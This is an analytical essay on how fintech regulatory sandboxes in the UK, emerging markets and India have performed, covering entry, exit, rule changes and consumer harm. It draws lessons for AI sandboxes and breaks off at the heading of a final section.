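# What emerging-market fintech sandboxes reveal about regulatory sandboxes for AI

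## How a regulatory sandbox works and what it is meant to produce

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited, supervised test of a new product on real users, often with some rules relaxed. Financial regulators developed the modern form for fintech, meaning financial services built on new technology, such as payment apps, online lending and automated investment advice. The word comes from software, where developers run suspicious code in an isolated "sandbox" so that it cannot damage the host machine. A regulatory sandbox is less isolated because its customers can lose real money, and much of the design work goes into limiting those losses.

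*How to Build a Regulatory Sandbox* (Jeník and Duff, 2020) defines the sandbox as a tool for developing evidence about how an innovation works and what outcomes it produces. Jeník and Duff wrote the guide for the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), a financial-inclusion body housed at the World Bank. They think most innovations do not need a sandbox. A regulator should first ask whether a rule change or guidance would settle the matter, and run a live test only if it still lacks facts it needs to make a decision.

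### One firm's passage through a sandbox

A hypothetical start-up wants to lend small sums to market traders. The traders have no payslips or credit history, so the firm scores them from their mobile-phone records. But it has no lending licence, and the country's rules require every lender to see proof of income.

The firm first submits an application, and the usual template for judging it comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the United Kingdom's conduct regulator for financial firms. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) proposed five criteria: the product belongs to financial services, it is new or significantly different, it offers an identifiable benefit to consumers, the firm needs a sandbox to test it, and the firm has researched the rules and risks. The need criterion does most to keep a sandbox from becoming a general favour to start-ups. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox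 eligibility criteria*, a firm has a stronger case for need if its product fits badly into the existing rules, and a weaker one if it could answer its question without a live test. The trader lender meets this criterion because desk research cannot show whether its borrowers will repay.

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets a target of two to three weeks for a first screening and eight to twelve weeks for a full assessment by a panel of senior staff. Firms cannot appeal a rejection at the first stage. An accepted firm then has about four weeks to prepare, and a firm without a licence must apply for one separately.

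The next step is the test plan, which in Jeník and Duff's guide starts from a "regulatory hypothesis". For the trader lender, this might be that phone records predict repayment at least as well as payslips do. The plan lists the rules the regulator will relax, the figures the firm will report and the conditions for stopping the test. When a bank in Taiwan tested credit scoring from phone data, it tracked the number of applications and approvals, the time customer checks took, the accuracy of the credit model and the default rate.

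The plan also caps the number of customers and the amount of money involved. Suppose the regulator allows 500 borrowers and a single loan of at most $200 each. The firm can then lend no more than $100,000 in the whole test, and a flawed scoring model can push at most 500 people into debt they cannot repay. Caps do not protect the individual borrower who gets a bad loan, so the regulator needs other safeguards. The FCA considered admitting only customers who had given informed consent, as clinical trials do. It thought that the risks would be hard to explain, that people who knew they were in a test might behave differently, and that cautious people would stay out, leaving an unusual group of customers. It preferred to agree on disclosure and compensation case by case. In the sandbox's first year, for example, human advisers checked the output of automated investment advice, and many firms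 sending money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the funds went missing.

During the test, the firm reports weekly or monthly, and the regulator can ask for more data, visit the firm or halt the test. Tests at the FCA normally run for about six months. It matters who writes the final report, which is the firm itself in Kenya but an independent auditor in Bahrain.

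When the test ends, the firm leaves the sandbox. Jeník and Duff call a test "successful" if it simply ran as planned. Even after a successful test, the product may not go to market, because the regulator judges it unfit or the firm loses interest. If both want to continue, the firm can get an ordinary licence or a conditional permission with some exemptions, or it can wait for the regulator to change the rule. For the trader lender, a full licence would solve only the first of its two problems. Unless the regulator extends the relief or rewrites the proof-of-income rule, that rule applies again after the test, and the firm has to ask for payslips that its customers do not have.

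### The forms of relief, and the innovation hub

"Relief" covers any easing of rules for a sandbox firm. The mildest common form is restricted authorisation, a licence that permits only the test, with requirements scaled down to match. The FCA used it more than any other tool in the sandbox's first year. A waiver goes further and removes or modifies a particular rule for one firm. The FCA cannot waive legislation. It may waive a rule only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose in that case, and only if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives.

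Individual guidance leaves every rule in place but explains how the regulator interprets a rule for a particular firm's test. A firm that follows the explanation can count on not facing enforcement. In a no-action letter, the regulator states that it does not intend to take action against the firm over a described activity. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the FCA's letters last only as long as the test and cover only its own disciplinary action, so a customer who loses money can still pursue the firm.

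Finally, an exemption frees the firm from the licensing requirement altogether. The FCA considered this in 2015 but dropped it because European Union law, which then bound the UK, required many kinds of financial firm to hold an authorisation. Australia introduced an exemption in December 2016 that let eligible firms start testing once they had notified the securities regulator, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). Only one start-up used the scheme in its first seven months because it tightly restricted what firms could offer. The government later widened the range of products and extended the exemption from 12 months to 24.

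These forms of relief differ in whether they excuse a firm from a rule. In the FCA's original plan, only the waiver covered conduct that would otherwise break a rule. Guidance and no-action letters gave firms certainty about tests that the FCA already believed to be compliant. A sandbox can therefore grant a lot of relief while excusing firms from very little, and the number of firms admitted does not show how many were excused from a rule.

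An innovation hub, or innovation office, is a contact point where a regulator advises firms on how the rules apply to them, generally without running tests. A hub could tell the trader lender which licence it needs and confirm that the proof-of-income rule applies, but it could not let the firm lend. Hubs are cheaper to run and can serve far more firms. German supervisors chose a hub over a sandbox partly because their mandate does not include promoting competition and partly because they feared a conflict of interest in sponsoring firms they also had to police, according to the World Bank's *Innovation Hub*. In 2019 UNSGSA, the office of the United Nations special advocate for inclusive finance, publicised the finding that sandboxes are neither necessary nor sufficient for bringing excluded people into the financial system, and innovation offices and other tools can achieve similar results.

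### Where the idea came from and why it spread

The FCA announced its sandbox in a November 2015 report to the British Treasury and opened it to applications in June 2016. The report reflects the FCA's duty to promote competition. Three of the four expected benefits concern firms: a quicker and perhaps cheaper route to market, easier access to finance, and more products tested and launched. The fourth is that the FCA could help firms build consumer safeguards into new products. The report does not list finding out which rules to change as an expected benefit.

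Regulators in emerging and developing economies took up the idea quickly and had launched or announced 52 of the 73 fintech sandboxes that the World Bank counted in 2020. Some wanted evidence for adapting rules that predated mobile money and online lending. Others wanted to signal to firms and investors that they were open to innovation, and the World Bank notes that some wanted to emulate their peers. Financial inclusion was a further reason to adopt sandboxes, one that had not applied in London. CGAP's *Regulation for Inclusive Digital Finance* presents live experiments as a way for regulators to make faster and better-informed decisions about services for people excluded from formal finance.

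The central bank of the Philippines also set a local precedent, though nobody called it a sandbox. In 2004 it let two telecommunications companies test mobile money under close supervision, when no rules for it existed. In 2009 it issued guidelines on electronic money that grew out of the experiment.

Morocco's central bank studied the option with World Bank help and decided against a sandbox. It preferred not to regulate firms one by one, and it found the experience of other countries inconclusive. Most of the fintech applications it received already fitted the existing rules. It also foresaw the trader lender's problem, that a firm might leave the sandbox with a good result and still be unable to operate because legislation is slow and uncertain.

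### Learning and forbearance

A sandbox test can produce both regulatory learning and regulatory forbearance. Regulatory learning is knowledge that a regulator gains from the test and uses in its rules, guidance or supervision. Regulatory forbearance is the regulator's choice not to apply or enforce a rule that would otherwise bind the firm. Supporters of sandboxes tend to advertise the learning, while critics tend to suspect forbearance. The two often occur together because a prohibited product has no track record. To find out how often the traders default, the regulator has to let somebody lend to them without payslips. The waiver that makes this possible also gives the firm customers, income and a head start on its competitors.

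Regulators often hold off on regulating a new business without setting up a test. Chinese authorities, for example, let online platforms that matched private lenders with borrowers grow for years before regulating them. According to the World Bank, there were 3,448 platforms by the end of 2015, and 1,031 of them were struggling to repay investors, were under criminal investigation or had owners who had disappeared with the money. The regulators learned something from this, but at the investors' expense. The Philippine trial also let firms operate before there were rules, but it involved two companies that regulators watched closely, and it led to guidelines for all firms.

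What a sandbox mainly produces depends partly on what its tests measure. Many firms in the FCA's first cohorts (groups of firms admitted in the same round) used their tests to find out whether customers wanted the product and what they would pay. The results were useful to the firms, but the regulator could learn little about risk from them. Jeník and Duff make the same complaint about sandboxes that put large cohorts through at once to promote competition.

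PolicyPal, a Singaporean start-up, tested software that read people's insurance policies and pointed out gaps in their cover. The regulator worried that a wrong recommendation could leave somebody uninsured against a serious loss, so it had an insurance professional review the same policies in person and compared the results. The software found similar gaps, and the regulator approved the launch. The test produced safety learning, the part of regulatory learning that concerns how a product harms people, how often, and what prevents it. This required a specific harm to test for and something to compare the product with, and admission to a sandbox does not guarantee either.

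It also matters what happens to the regulatory relief after the test. If the relief lapses, or the regulator turns it into a rule that every firm can use, the public gets something in return for the risk that test customers took. If it simply continues for one firm, the regulator is still granting forbearance after the experiment has ended. The World Bank warns that this can happen unintentionally when a regulator lacks the staff to adjust its rules and lets firms leave the sandbox with fewer obligations than established competitors.

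### Four measures

Very different sandboxes can be compared on three questions. The first is who enters, which covers how many firms apply, how many the regulator admits, and whether they are start-ups that the rules had kept out or large companies with their own compliance departments. The second is how firms exit, whether by licence, conditional permission, a finding that the product works, withdrawal or rejection. The third is whether a rule changed. A rule change is the best outward sign that a regulator used what it learned, but it is an imperfect one, because a test can rightly persuade a regulator to leave a rule alone. Rules also change for reasons that have little to do with the tests, such as the conversation between regulators and firms, which some policymakers credited in interviews with the World Bank.

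Governments now want AI sandboxes for reasons similar to those of the fintech regulators. AI products change faster than legislation, and the companies that build them hold much of the knowledge about how they behave. A supervised test could let governments see that behavior for themselves, and it also gives them something to offer companies that complain about new rules. AI sandboxes should therefore also be judged on a fourth measure, whether anyone learned anything about harm.

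In its first year, the FCA's sandbox received 146 applications for two cohorts and accepted 50 firms, of which 41 went on to test. Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90 percent of those were heading for a wider launch, a good record on entry and exit. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) also lists investment raised and business models revised among its indicators of success. It has no indicator for rule changes, although the FCA said it was feeding its insights into policy and supervision. Tests of digital-currency transfers exposed uncertain execution times and volatile exchange values as risks that firms would have to manage before expanding, but the report gives no figure for how often customers lost money.

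## What surveys across countries found

The FCA was the first regulator to publish figures on how its sandbox had performed. For most other countries, researchers have had to question regulators or compile public records. The main comparisons come from three studies published in 2019 and 2020. The broadest is the World Bank's 2020 study of 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries. Bank staff interviewed supervisors and a few firms, read public documents and drew on two surveys of financial authorities. They counted every scheme that a government called a sandbox, including some that regulators had announced but not yet opened. More than half of the 73 dated from 2018 or 2019 and about a fifth from the first half of 2020, so many had finished few tests or none.

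CGAP and the World Bank ran one of the two surveys, the *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019). Between February and April 2019, they asked 62 financial regulators about their sandboxes, innovation hubs and accelerators (programmes that coach start-ups). Thirty-one regulators from 28 countries responded, 27 of them in full. Regulators with results to show were probably more likely to respond. Individual countries' answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot match a reported rule change to a country and check it.

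The third study is *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), by the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a university research centre. Singapore's financial regulator supported the work. The study draws on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts in over 20 economies. These interviews explain what went wrong better than the surveys do, because regulators admitted things in private that they would probably not have said publicly.

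### How few firms got in

In the CGAP and World Bank survey, sandboxes had accepted 200 of 522 applications (38 percent), and innovation hubs had accepted 1,390 of 1,889 (74 percent). Across all the programmes, a quarter of rejections went to applicants that did not need the help on offer, and about another quarter went to applicants whose product was not genuinely new.

CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* used early responses to the same survey and reported averages of 13 applications per sandbox and 170 per innovation hub. The figure of 13 appears to count only successful applications. At 13 per sandbox, the 200 acceptances would imply about 15 sandboxes, while the 522 applications would imply 40, twice the number of regulators who answered the question. A separate survey by CCAF and the World Bank found a similar gap, with sandboxes helping 180 firms and innovation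 offices helping 2,163.

These comparisons measure little beyond how many firms each program reaches. A hub may count a firm as helped after one phone call, while a sandbox test takes months of staff time. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* acknowledges that the number of firms admitted is a poor guide to what a sandbox achieves or implies for policy.

Small enrollment is still a problem, since a regulator with one or two firms has little to compare. Few developing-country sandboxes in the World Bank's database had enrolled ten or more firms, and many entries give no number. Barbados had enrolled one firm, Bermuda two, Brunei five, and China and Colombia six each. Bahrain had enrolled 11, and the central bank of Indonesia 34. Hong Kong had the largest reported number among the emerging economies, at 46, though few people would consider it a developing financial market.

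Some regulators had to recruit applicants. In June 2017 Sierra Leone's central bank and several development agencies launched a competition for fintech firms, whose winners received money and automatic entry to the sandbox. Twenty firms applied, and four formed the first cohort in May 2018: a payments company, an electronic-money platform, an app for sending cash to farmers and an app that taught people about money. The bank assigned three full-time staff to the sandbox. In other countries no firm was ready to test, and the regulators closed their sandboxes.

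The firms admitted often did not focus on the poor customers whom many sandboxes were supposed to serve. CGAP examined public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes. About 30 percent of the projects involved payments, and nearly as many involved exchanges, settlement systems and other services that financial companies sell to one another. Fewer than a quarter addressed an obstacle that keeps people out of formal finance. Among the surveyed regulators, as many admitted established financial companies as admitted start-ups.

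### Testing the 50 percent figure

According to the World Bank, about 50 percent of regulators reported that live testing had led to a changed regulation, and 36 percent reported giving firms full authorisation. Another 7 percent had required a firm to change its business model. The study does not give the number of regulators behind these percentages. Their source is also unclear, because the chart credits the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, while the text credits the survey by CGAP and the World Bank. If half of all sandboxes do change a rule, that is a good record for such young programmes.

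The number of answers was probably very small. The survey's list of outcomes includes these three and a fourth, forcing a firm to leave the test early. The three published shares add up to 93 percent, which leaves 7 percent for the fourth. The smallest group that gives 50, 36, 7 and 7 percent after rounding is 14 answers, split seven, five, one and one, so "50 percent of regulators" would mean seven. This total is inferred from the percentages, but it fits the rest of the survey, in which only 18 regulators answered the question about safeguards in live tests. If each regulator could name only one outcome, the figures also understate how many had ever licensed a firm.

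CGAP and the World Bank also asked regulators in their survey whether their programmes had led to any regulatory changes. Eleven said yes and 13 said no, so 46 percent of those who answered reported a change. The question covered hubs and accelerators as well as sandboxes, so a regulator that had rewritten a form after talking to start-ups in its innovation office could answer yes. Seven respondents skipped the question. The 11 regulators that reported a change are 18 percent of the 62 approached. The true share could be higher, because some of the regulators that did not answer may also have changed rules.

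The wording does not define what counts as a change. The World Bank's advice to regulators on measuring their own results counts laws, directives, circulars, guidelines and explanatory notes. By that measure, an explanatory note that clarifies an old rule counts as much as a law that creates a new kind of licence. The respondents also judged for themselves whether the sandbox had caused the change. A regulator that has spent money and staff time on a sandbox has a reason to credit it with a reform that was already on the way.

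CGAP also examined the public record of the 12 sandboxes. It found little sign that they had produced formal changes in regulation, and noted that this contrasted with what regulators had reported in its survey. It said the effects might be informal, such as a regulator interpreting an existing rule differently, or might need more time to appear. A later CGAP article, *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*, again found little quantitative evidence that sandboxes drive substantial change. It suggested that tests can inform a reform without starting it, and gave Malaysia's rules on remote identity checks as an example.

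The two findings are compatible because regulators were reporting any change they connected with their programmes, while CGAP was looking for formal changes that an outsider could trace to a test. A change is easiest to trace when the new rule closely matches the product tested. In Dubai, the financial regulator let Sarwa, an automated investment adviser, operate under a restricted licence. It studied the business and wrote suitable rules during the test, and Sarwa then received a full licence. Malaysia's identity checks and Thailand's QR-code payments were also tested products that each matched a specific rule or standard.

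The effect of Colombia's sandbox is harder to judge. The World Bank credits the country's programme with new regulations on cybersecurity, cloud computing, payment systems and QR codes. But the sandbox had enrolled only six firms, and the programme also includes an innovation hub and a unit that improves the regulator's own technology. The regulations might have been informed by the firms' tests, by conversations in the hub, or by both.

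Regulators are more willing to say they learned something. In a survey by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, about 85 percent said a sandbox had helped them assess whether their legal framework was appropriate, and about 73 percent said it had built up their expertise in fintech. Neither question distinguishes between learning how a product works and learning how it hurts people.

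### Leaving with a good result and no general permission

The percentages also don't show what happened to individual firms after a successful test. PrivyID, an Indonesian company, wanted banks to accept its digital signatures on credit-card applications, which the rules did not allow. Applying to the sandbox took six months. Over the following year, the company and its partner banks processed more than 50,000 signed card applications, and the time needed to approve a card fell from 3–5 days to 15 minutes. Some customers could not find the message containing their signature link, so PrivyID added facial recognition as another way to sign.

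PrivyID left the sandbox in August 2020 after passing every test, with no failed signatures or applications. Each bank that wanted to use the product still needed explicit approval from the central bank and a permit from a second regulator for the identity check. The company said it was very happy with the process and had gained from its closeness to the regulator, although few customers had taken up the product.

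Riha, a payments company in Rwanda, had been in the central bank's sandbox for nearly two years, four times as long as a normal FCA test, and was the only firm there. Riha said it could not have operated without the sandbox, and the central bank said it had come to understand new technology better. But neither could yet say whether full authorisation would require a new kind of licence. The long test may have been the right choice for an unfamiliar product, but it meant that a temporary arrangement was being used in place of a licence.

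### The price, and the cheaper alternatives

Sandboxes cost from $25,000 to more than $1 million and had between one and 25 full-time employees, according to CGAP. Those in developing economies cost $25,000 to $100,000. These sums are hard to compare because some regulators included salaries and others did not. Nearly all regulators paid for their sandboxes from their core budgets, and only one charged firms to apply. The regulators that spent the most and employed the most staff also accepted the most firms.

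Regulators have to start work on a sandbox long before the first firm applies. In one developing economy, the design had taken 18 months and was still unfinished when the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF described it. Between 10 and 15 senior managers had each spent about six days in consultations, and around 18 staff had attended a three-day workshop. That is about 114 to 144 working days, excluding the time of the people drafting the rules. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need, and about a quarter had launched a sandbox without first checking feasibility, demand or likely results.

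The most quoted evidence on how often a live test is needed comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which runs one of the oldest sandboxes and treats it as a last resort. It gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with the sandbox, and 40 of them applied. About 30 of the 40 later withdrew or received permission to go ahead without a sandbox, which is the source of the claim that 75 percent of applicants did not need one.

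The published figure does not fully support the claim. It comes from a single interview with an official of the authority, and it combines firms that got permission to launch with firms that withdrew. The first group had their questions answered, but the second may have run out of money or patience. The figure shows that at most about ten of the original 140 firms that sought advice ended up in a test, but not how many of the others got what they needed.

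Partly because of the Singapore figure, the UN report concludes that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for financial inclusion. It adds that licences with lighter requirements for small, low-risk firms can lower costs for everyone in the market, while a sandbox lowers them only for the firms it admits. A test also does not remove wider obstacles, and may draw staff away from reforms that would. The authors worry more about this diversion than about sandbox firms escaping oversight, which early critics feared.

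This judgement is based on interviews, as no one had measured the effect of sandboxes on access to finance, and the report says that data were limited. But the World Bank came to a similar view a year later. It identified 23 sandboxes with inclusion as a goal or theme, and found little evidence that those with an explicit inclusion mandate had done more for excluded people than sandboxes set up simply to encourage innovation.

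### No recorded complaints

According to the World Bank's study, no jurisdiction had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm. This is weak evidence that customers came to no harm, because an absence of complaints can have other causes.

Most tests were small by design. If a product seriously harms one customer in a thousand, a test with 500 customers will probably harm no one. Many sandboxes had also run for less than two years, while the damage from a bad insurance policy may not be visible until the customer makes a claim. Some victims never find out. When a faulty scoring model turns down borrowers, they see only a refusal and cannot know that a better model would have approved the loan.

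It is also unclear whether anyone was collecting complaints systematically. The World Bank suggests surveying customers after a test, which implies that regulators did not routinely do so. According to CGAP, almost 70 percent of the 23 surveyed regulators with sandboxes had consumer safeguards in place. Some of the others may not have started testing, but where a sandbox has no complaints procedure, a lack of recorded complaints is weak evidence of how customers fared. To learn about safety from an absence of complaints, a regulator would need to know how many people used each product, what problems it had checked for and how long it had monitored the test.

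### Money raised by sandbox firms

Investment is easier to count, and regulators have been more eager to report it. In the UK, 40 percent of the start-ups that went through the FCA's sandbox received investment during or after their test, according to the World Bank. South Korea's financial regulator evaluated its own sandbox in 2019 and reported that 11 firms had attracted 120 billion won, 23 had created 225 jobs, and seven had expanded abroad or were in talks to do so.

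None of these figures has a comparison group. The regulator chooses firms that are innovative and ready to test, and investors look for similar qualities, so many of the firms might have raised the money anyway. A convincing comparison would follow similar firms that the regulator turned away or admitted later. The World Bank also found no clear evidence that firms stayed active and profitable after entering the market.

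Even if sandboxes were proven to increase firms' funding, it would be unclear why investors invested. They might have learned from the test that the product worked, or they might have valued the regulator's apparent endorsement. The World Bank worries about apparent endorsement because it gives the chosen firms an advantage over equally good competitors. In either case, the funding is not evidence that the product is safe for its users or that the regulator has learned anything it can use in its rules.

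### From 38 applications to two tests

Small national sandboxes could pool their evidence by testing the same product in several countries. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of regulators formed in January 2019, tried to arrange this. Seventeen regulators joined its pilot and received 44 applications, and some firms had to file as many as 17 separate forms. Eight firms reached the planning stage. The legal news site JD Supra reported that none could produce a test plan that met every country's requirements, and the pilot ended without a test.

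The network tried again in October 2020 with 23 regulators, a single application form and a lead regulator for each firm. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) reports that nine of the 38 applicants reached the planning stage and two went on to live tests, which ran between July and December 2021. The main obstacle was still that a firm had to satisfy the separate entry criteria of every regulator it wanted to test with. The regulators had said from the start that they would not harmonise their rules. Some required a licence or a licensed local partner, which many applicants lacked. Some of the proposed ideas were also too undeveloped to test.

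Both surviving products were tools for regulators. Bedrock AI's software searched company disclosures for warning signs of misconduct or crisis, and regulators tried it on sample documents. They found that it did in seconds what would take a forensic analyst several hours, and Canadian regulators continued working with the firm. The other company, Business Reporting – Advisory Group, developed a template for regulators to monitor how financial firms handle environmental risks. After two rounds and 82 applications, the network had not tested any consumer product in more than one country.

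### The African count

Governments kept opening sandboxes anyway. In *Africa Sandboxes Outlook*, Amutorine, Rozo-Paz and Oyango (2025) surveyed Africa's sandboxes between January and October 2024 for the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation that promotes responsible uses of data. They found 25 national sandboxes in 15 countries, most of them in finance, and two regional ones. Neither regional sandbox is a regulatory one, which shows how loosely the word is used. One is a platform where developers can try out the software connections of Ecobank, a bank operating in 33 African countries, and the other gives researchers access to satellite data.

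Some of the African programmes have run as many as seven rounds, which the authors take as proof that sandboxes are useful and successful. The repeated rounds suggest that regulators and firms found them worth continuing, but a regulator can run seven rounds without changing any rules or measuring any harm. There are signs of this gap in what the authors found online about African sandboxes, most of which covered the products that came out of them, with less about regulation. The authors also identified one recently opened sandbox that covered AI.

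## India: from 123 applications to 21 exits

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, has run a sandbox since 2019. By April 2025, according to its published count, it had received 123 applications, shortlisted 36 firms for testing and recorded 20 "successful" exits, with the fifth cohort still testing. One firm from that cohort exited in August, bringing the total to 21. The RBI had shortlisted 29 percent of applications, and 58 percent of the shortlisted firms had exited successfully.

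The RBI's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026) includes a newer count, up to 31 March 2026. Firms can file "on tap" applications at any time, outside a cohort.

| Round | Applications | Shortlisted | Successful exits | Share shortlisted | Share of shortlisted that exited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 | 30% | 50% |
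| Small-business lending | 22 | 8 | 5 | 36% | 63% |
| Fraud prevention | 9 | 6 | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| Theme-neutral | 22 | 5 | 1 | 23% | 20% |
| On tap | 22 | 4 | 2 | 18% | 50% |
| Total | 134 | 37 | 21 | 28% | 57% |

These are large numbers by international standards, however one reads CGAP's worldwide average of 13 applications per sandbox. The share shortlisted mostly reflects demand rather than how strict the RBI is, because the RBI admitted between five and eight firms to every cohort, whether 32 had applied or nine. The success rates are based on even smaller numbers. They fell from six out of six to one out of five, but two more exits would have put the fifth cohort roughly level with the third.

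The table does not account for 16 shortlisted firms. Two came through the on-tap route and may still be testing, but the other 14 belonged to cohorts that the RBI has completed. Under the sandbox's rules, the RBI can stop a test if a firm misses its agreed targets, breaks a condition, acts against its customers' interests or suffers a data breach. It can also end a firm's participation if the firm finds no partner and never starts testing. When the RBI announced the fourth cohort's exits, it named the three viable products and did not say why the other three firms were missing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing firm had a lending model that hurt borrowers or never found a bank to work with. Other lenders could probably have learned more from a model that hurt borrowers than from most of the successful products.

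### What a successful exit allows

The RBI's sandbox framework, which the Indian tax and law site TaxGuru reproduces in full, requires each firm to agree with the RBI on test scenarios, expected outcomes and "boundary conditions". These conditions can include the usual limits on time, customers and transactions, as well as a cap on customer losses. Testing lasts up to five months, and the firm reports every two weeks. The RBI's fintech department then takes about a month to decide whether the product is viable.

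The RBI's verdict on successful products has hardly changed since the first cohort. In its *Regulatory Sandbox (RS)* announcement of September 2021, all six products were "viable within the boundary conditions defined during testing", and regulated firms could consider adopting them if they complied with the applicable rules. The RBI said almost the same of the single product that passed in August 2025. This means that a product did what the firm and the RBI had agreed, for a limited number of customers over a few months. The verdict does not give the firm a licence or change a rule, and under the framework a successful firm may still need regulatory approval before a wider launch.

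Any regulatory relief expires when the test ends, and the firm must tell its test customers that it has ended and take them off the service. An Indian firm therefore cannot keep the customers it gained under relaxed rules, and it loses much of the head start that a sandbox can give.

Such an exit is still useful to many of the firms, because they sell technology to banks and lenders that already have licences, and can show the exit to the next bank as a reference. Bahwan Cybertek tested software that monitors transactions for fraud, with IDBI Bank as its partner. The one product to pass in the fifth cohort came from the Indian Banks' Digital Infrastructure Company, which worked with ICICI Bank, HDFC Bank and two other financial firms. Its platform turns a large company's accepted invoices into digital tokens that suppliers can pass down the supply chain, so that small businesses several steps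 away can borrow against them. The entrants were not all start-ups. Outlook Business' *Five MSME Lending Products Complete Test Phase Under RBI's Regulatory Sandbox Scheme* lists the Small Industries Development Bank of India, a state development bank, among the five successful firms in the small-business lending cohort.

The RBI's sandbox framework gives it little room to relax rules. It may relax requirements on liquidity, board composition, management experience, financial soundness and track record, which mostly concern the firm's maturity. It will not relax requirements on customer privacy, the security of transactions and payment data, or checks on identity and money laundering. The framework rules out legal waivers but also lists "statutory restrictions" among the requirements that may be relaxed, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile. The RBI did not mention relief in its exit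 announcements for the fourth and fifth cohorts, so outsiders cannot tell how many firms received any.

Test customers get more protection than the UK's FCA required. Firms must explain the risks and the available compensation, obtain explicit consent and let customers withdraw. They must also carry liability insurance until three months after they leave the sandbox, which is long enough to discover a failed payment but perhaps too short to discover a bad loan.

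One product from the fourth cohort closely resembles the trader lender's scoring model. Trusting Social, working with two lenders, used data on mobile-phone subscribers to estimate the default risk of loan applicants, including those with no credit history. The RBI found the product viable, but its announcement didn't include the default rate, the number of borrowers or a comparison with conventional scoring. The RBI may well have seen all of this in the fortnightly reports, but a bank deciding whether to buy the score, or a foreign regulator deciding whether to allow something similar, can learn only from the announcement that the product passed.

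### Offline payments and other candidates for a changed rule

The rule most likely to have come out of the sandbox covers payments made without an internet or telephone connection. The first cohort included PaySe, which the RBI described as an offline digital cash product for rural areas, starting with self-help groups. The cohort exited in September 2021, the RBI announced a national framework for offline payments in October, and the rules followed in January 2022. Nasscom, India's technology trade body, presents the framework as a result of the cohort.

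The RBI's *Framework for Facilitating Small Value Digital Payments in Offline Mode* (2022) instead attributes the rules to a separate pilot scheme and does not mention the sandbox. The RBI authorised that scheme in August 2020, and firms ran the pilots from September 2020 to July 2021. Nasscom gives the same dates for the sandbox tests, but the RBI did not announce the start of sandbox testing until November and December 2020, so Nasscom seems to have confused the two programmes. PaySe's results may still have influenced the officials drafting the rules, but the documented link is weak.

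The pilot scheme is a good example of regulatory learning. When authorising it, the RBI said it would decide whether to formalise offline payments based on the experience gained. The resulting rules apply to all authorised payment firms. They allow offline payments only face to face, and since the latest update they have capped most of them at 500 rupees each, with a total limit of 2,000 rupees before the customer has to go online again. These caps resemble the boundary conditions of a sandbox test, but they apply to the whole market and have no end date.

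The first cohort has a stronger link to payments on basic mobile phones. The RBI's *Statement on Developmental and Regulatory Policies* (2021) proposed a product that would let people without smartphones use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant-payment system. By the estimates it cited, India had about 1.18 billion mobile users and 740 million smartphones, which leaves some 440 million people with basic phones. An older service based on dialling a short code had not caught on. The RBI wrote that firms in the first cohort had demonstrated payments on basic phones, and that their products, together with other solutions, would make the new service possible. In the statement, the RBI credits the sandbox with helping a new payment service but does not say that any rule had stood in the way.

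There is also weak evidence that the RBI learned from a firm that did not pass. Epifi, a member of the fifth cohort, proposed to open bank accounts for Indians living abroad after checking their identity by video, according to Adda247's *RBI’s 5th Cohort Regulatory Sandbox*. Its product is missing from the exit announcement, but the RBI's agenda for 2026–27 includes extending video identity checks to these customers. The RBI does not link this plan to Epifi and could have reached the idea without it.

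The sandbox's entry criteria help explain why rule changes are hard to find. The FCA asks whether a firm needs a sandbox. In India, a firm can enter by showing that a regulation blocks its product or that a necessary regulation is missing, but also by showing that the product fills a market gap and benefits consumers or the industry. A product admitted for filling a market gap may already comply with existing rules, in which case the RBI would have no rule to change even if the test succeeded.

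### From cohorts to continuous applications

The RBI revised the framework in February 2024, after four and a half years and four cohorts. It extended the timetable from seven months to nine, not counting a month of initial screening, and required firms to comply with India's 2023 data protection law. The fifth cohort still overran the longer timetable, with its only successful firm exiting more than 20 months after applications closed at the end of November 2023.

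Firms also had to wait for a cohort with the right theme. In October 2021 the RBI began accepting applications at any time ("on tap") for the themes of earlier cohorts, and in April 2025 it opened this route to any product within its remit. Its list of suggested topics includes AI and machine learning, alternative credit scoring, remote electronic checks of customers' identity (eKYC) and the detection of accounts used to move stolen money. The 2024 framework had already listed AI among the technologies that firms could test.

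The change has not led to many tests. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the total number of on-tap applications rose from 11 to 22, but the RBI shortlisted just one more firm and none exited. In the same period, about 1,100 people attended the ten sessions of Finquiry, where fintech firms can ask the RBI to clarify its rules. Continuous entry suits AI developers, whose products may be out of date by the time a suitable cohort opens. But it also makes firms with similar products less likely to test at the same time, so their results are harder to compare.

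The RBI also plans to examine, as part of its payments strategy to 2028, whether to recognise small payment providers under a "perpetual regulatory sandbox structure", according to the brokerage JKBFSL. This would amount to a new category of licence if the RBI set the same lighter conditions for every small provider. Negotiating the conditions firm by firm would instead make temporary regulatory relief permanent.

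### An AI sandbox without relief, and leniency outside it

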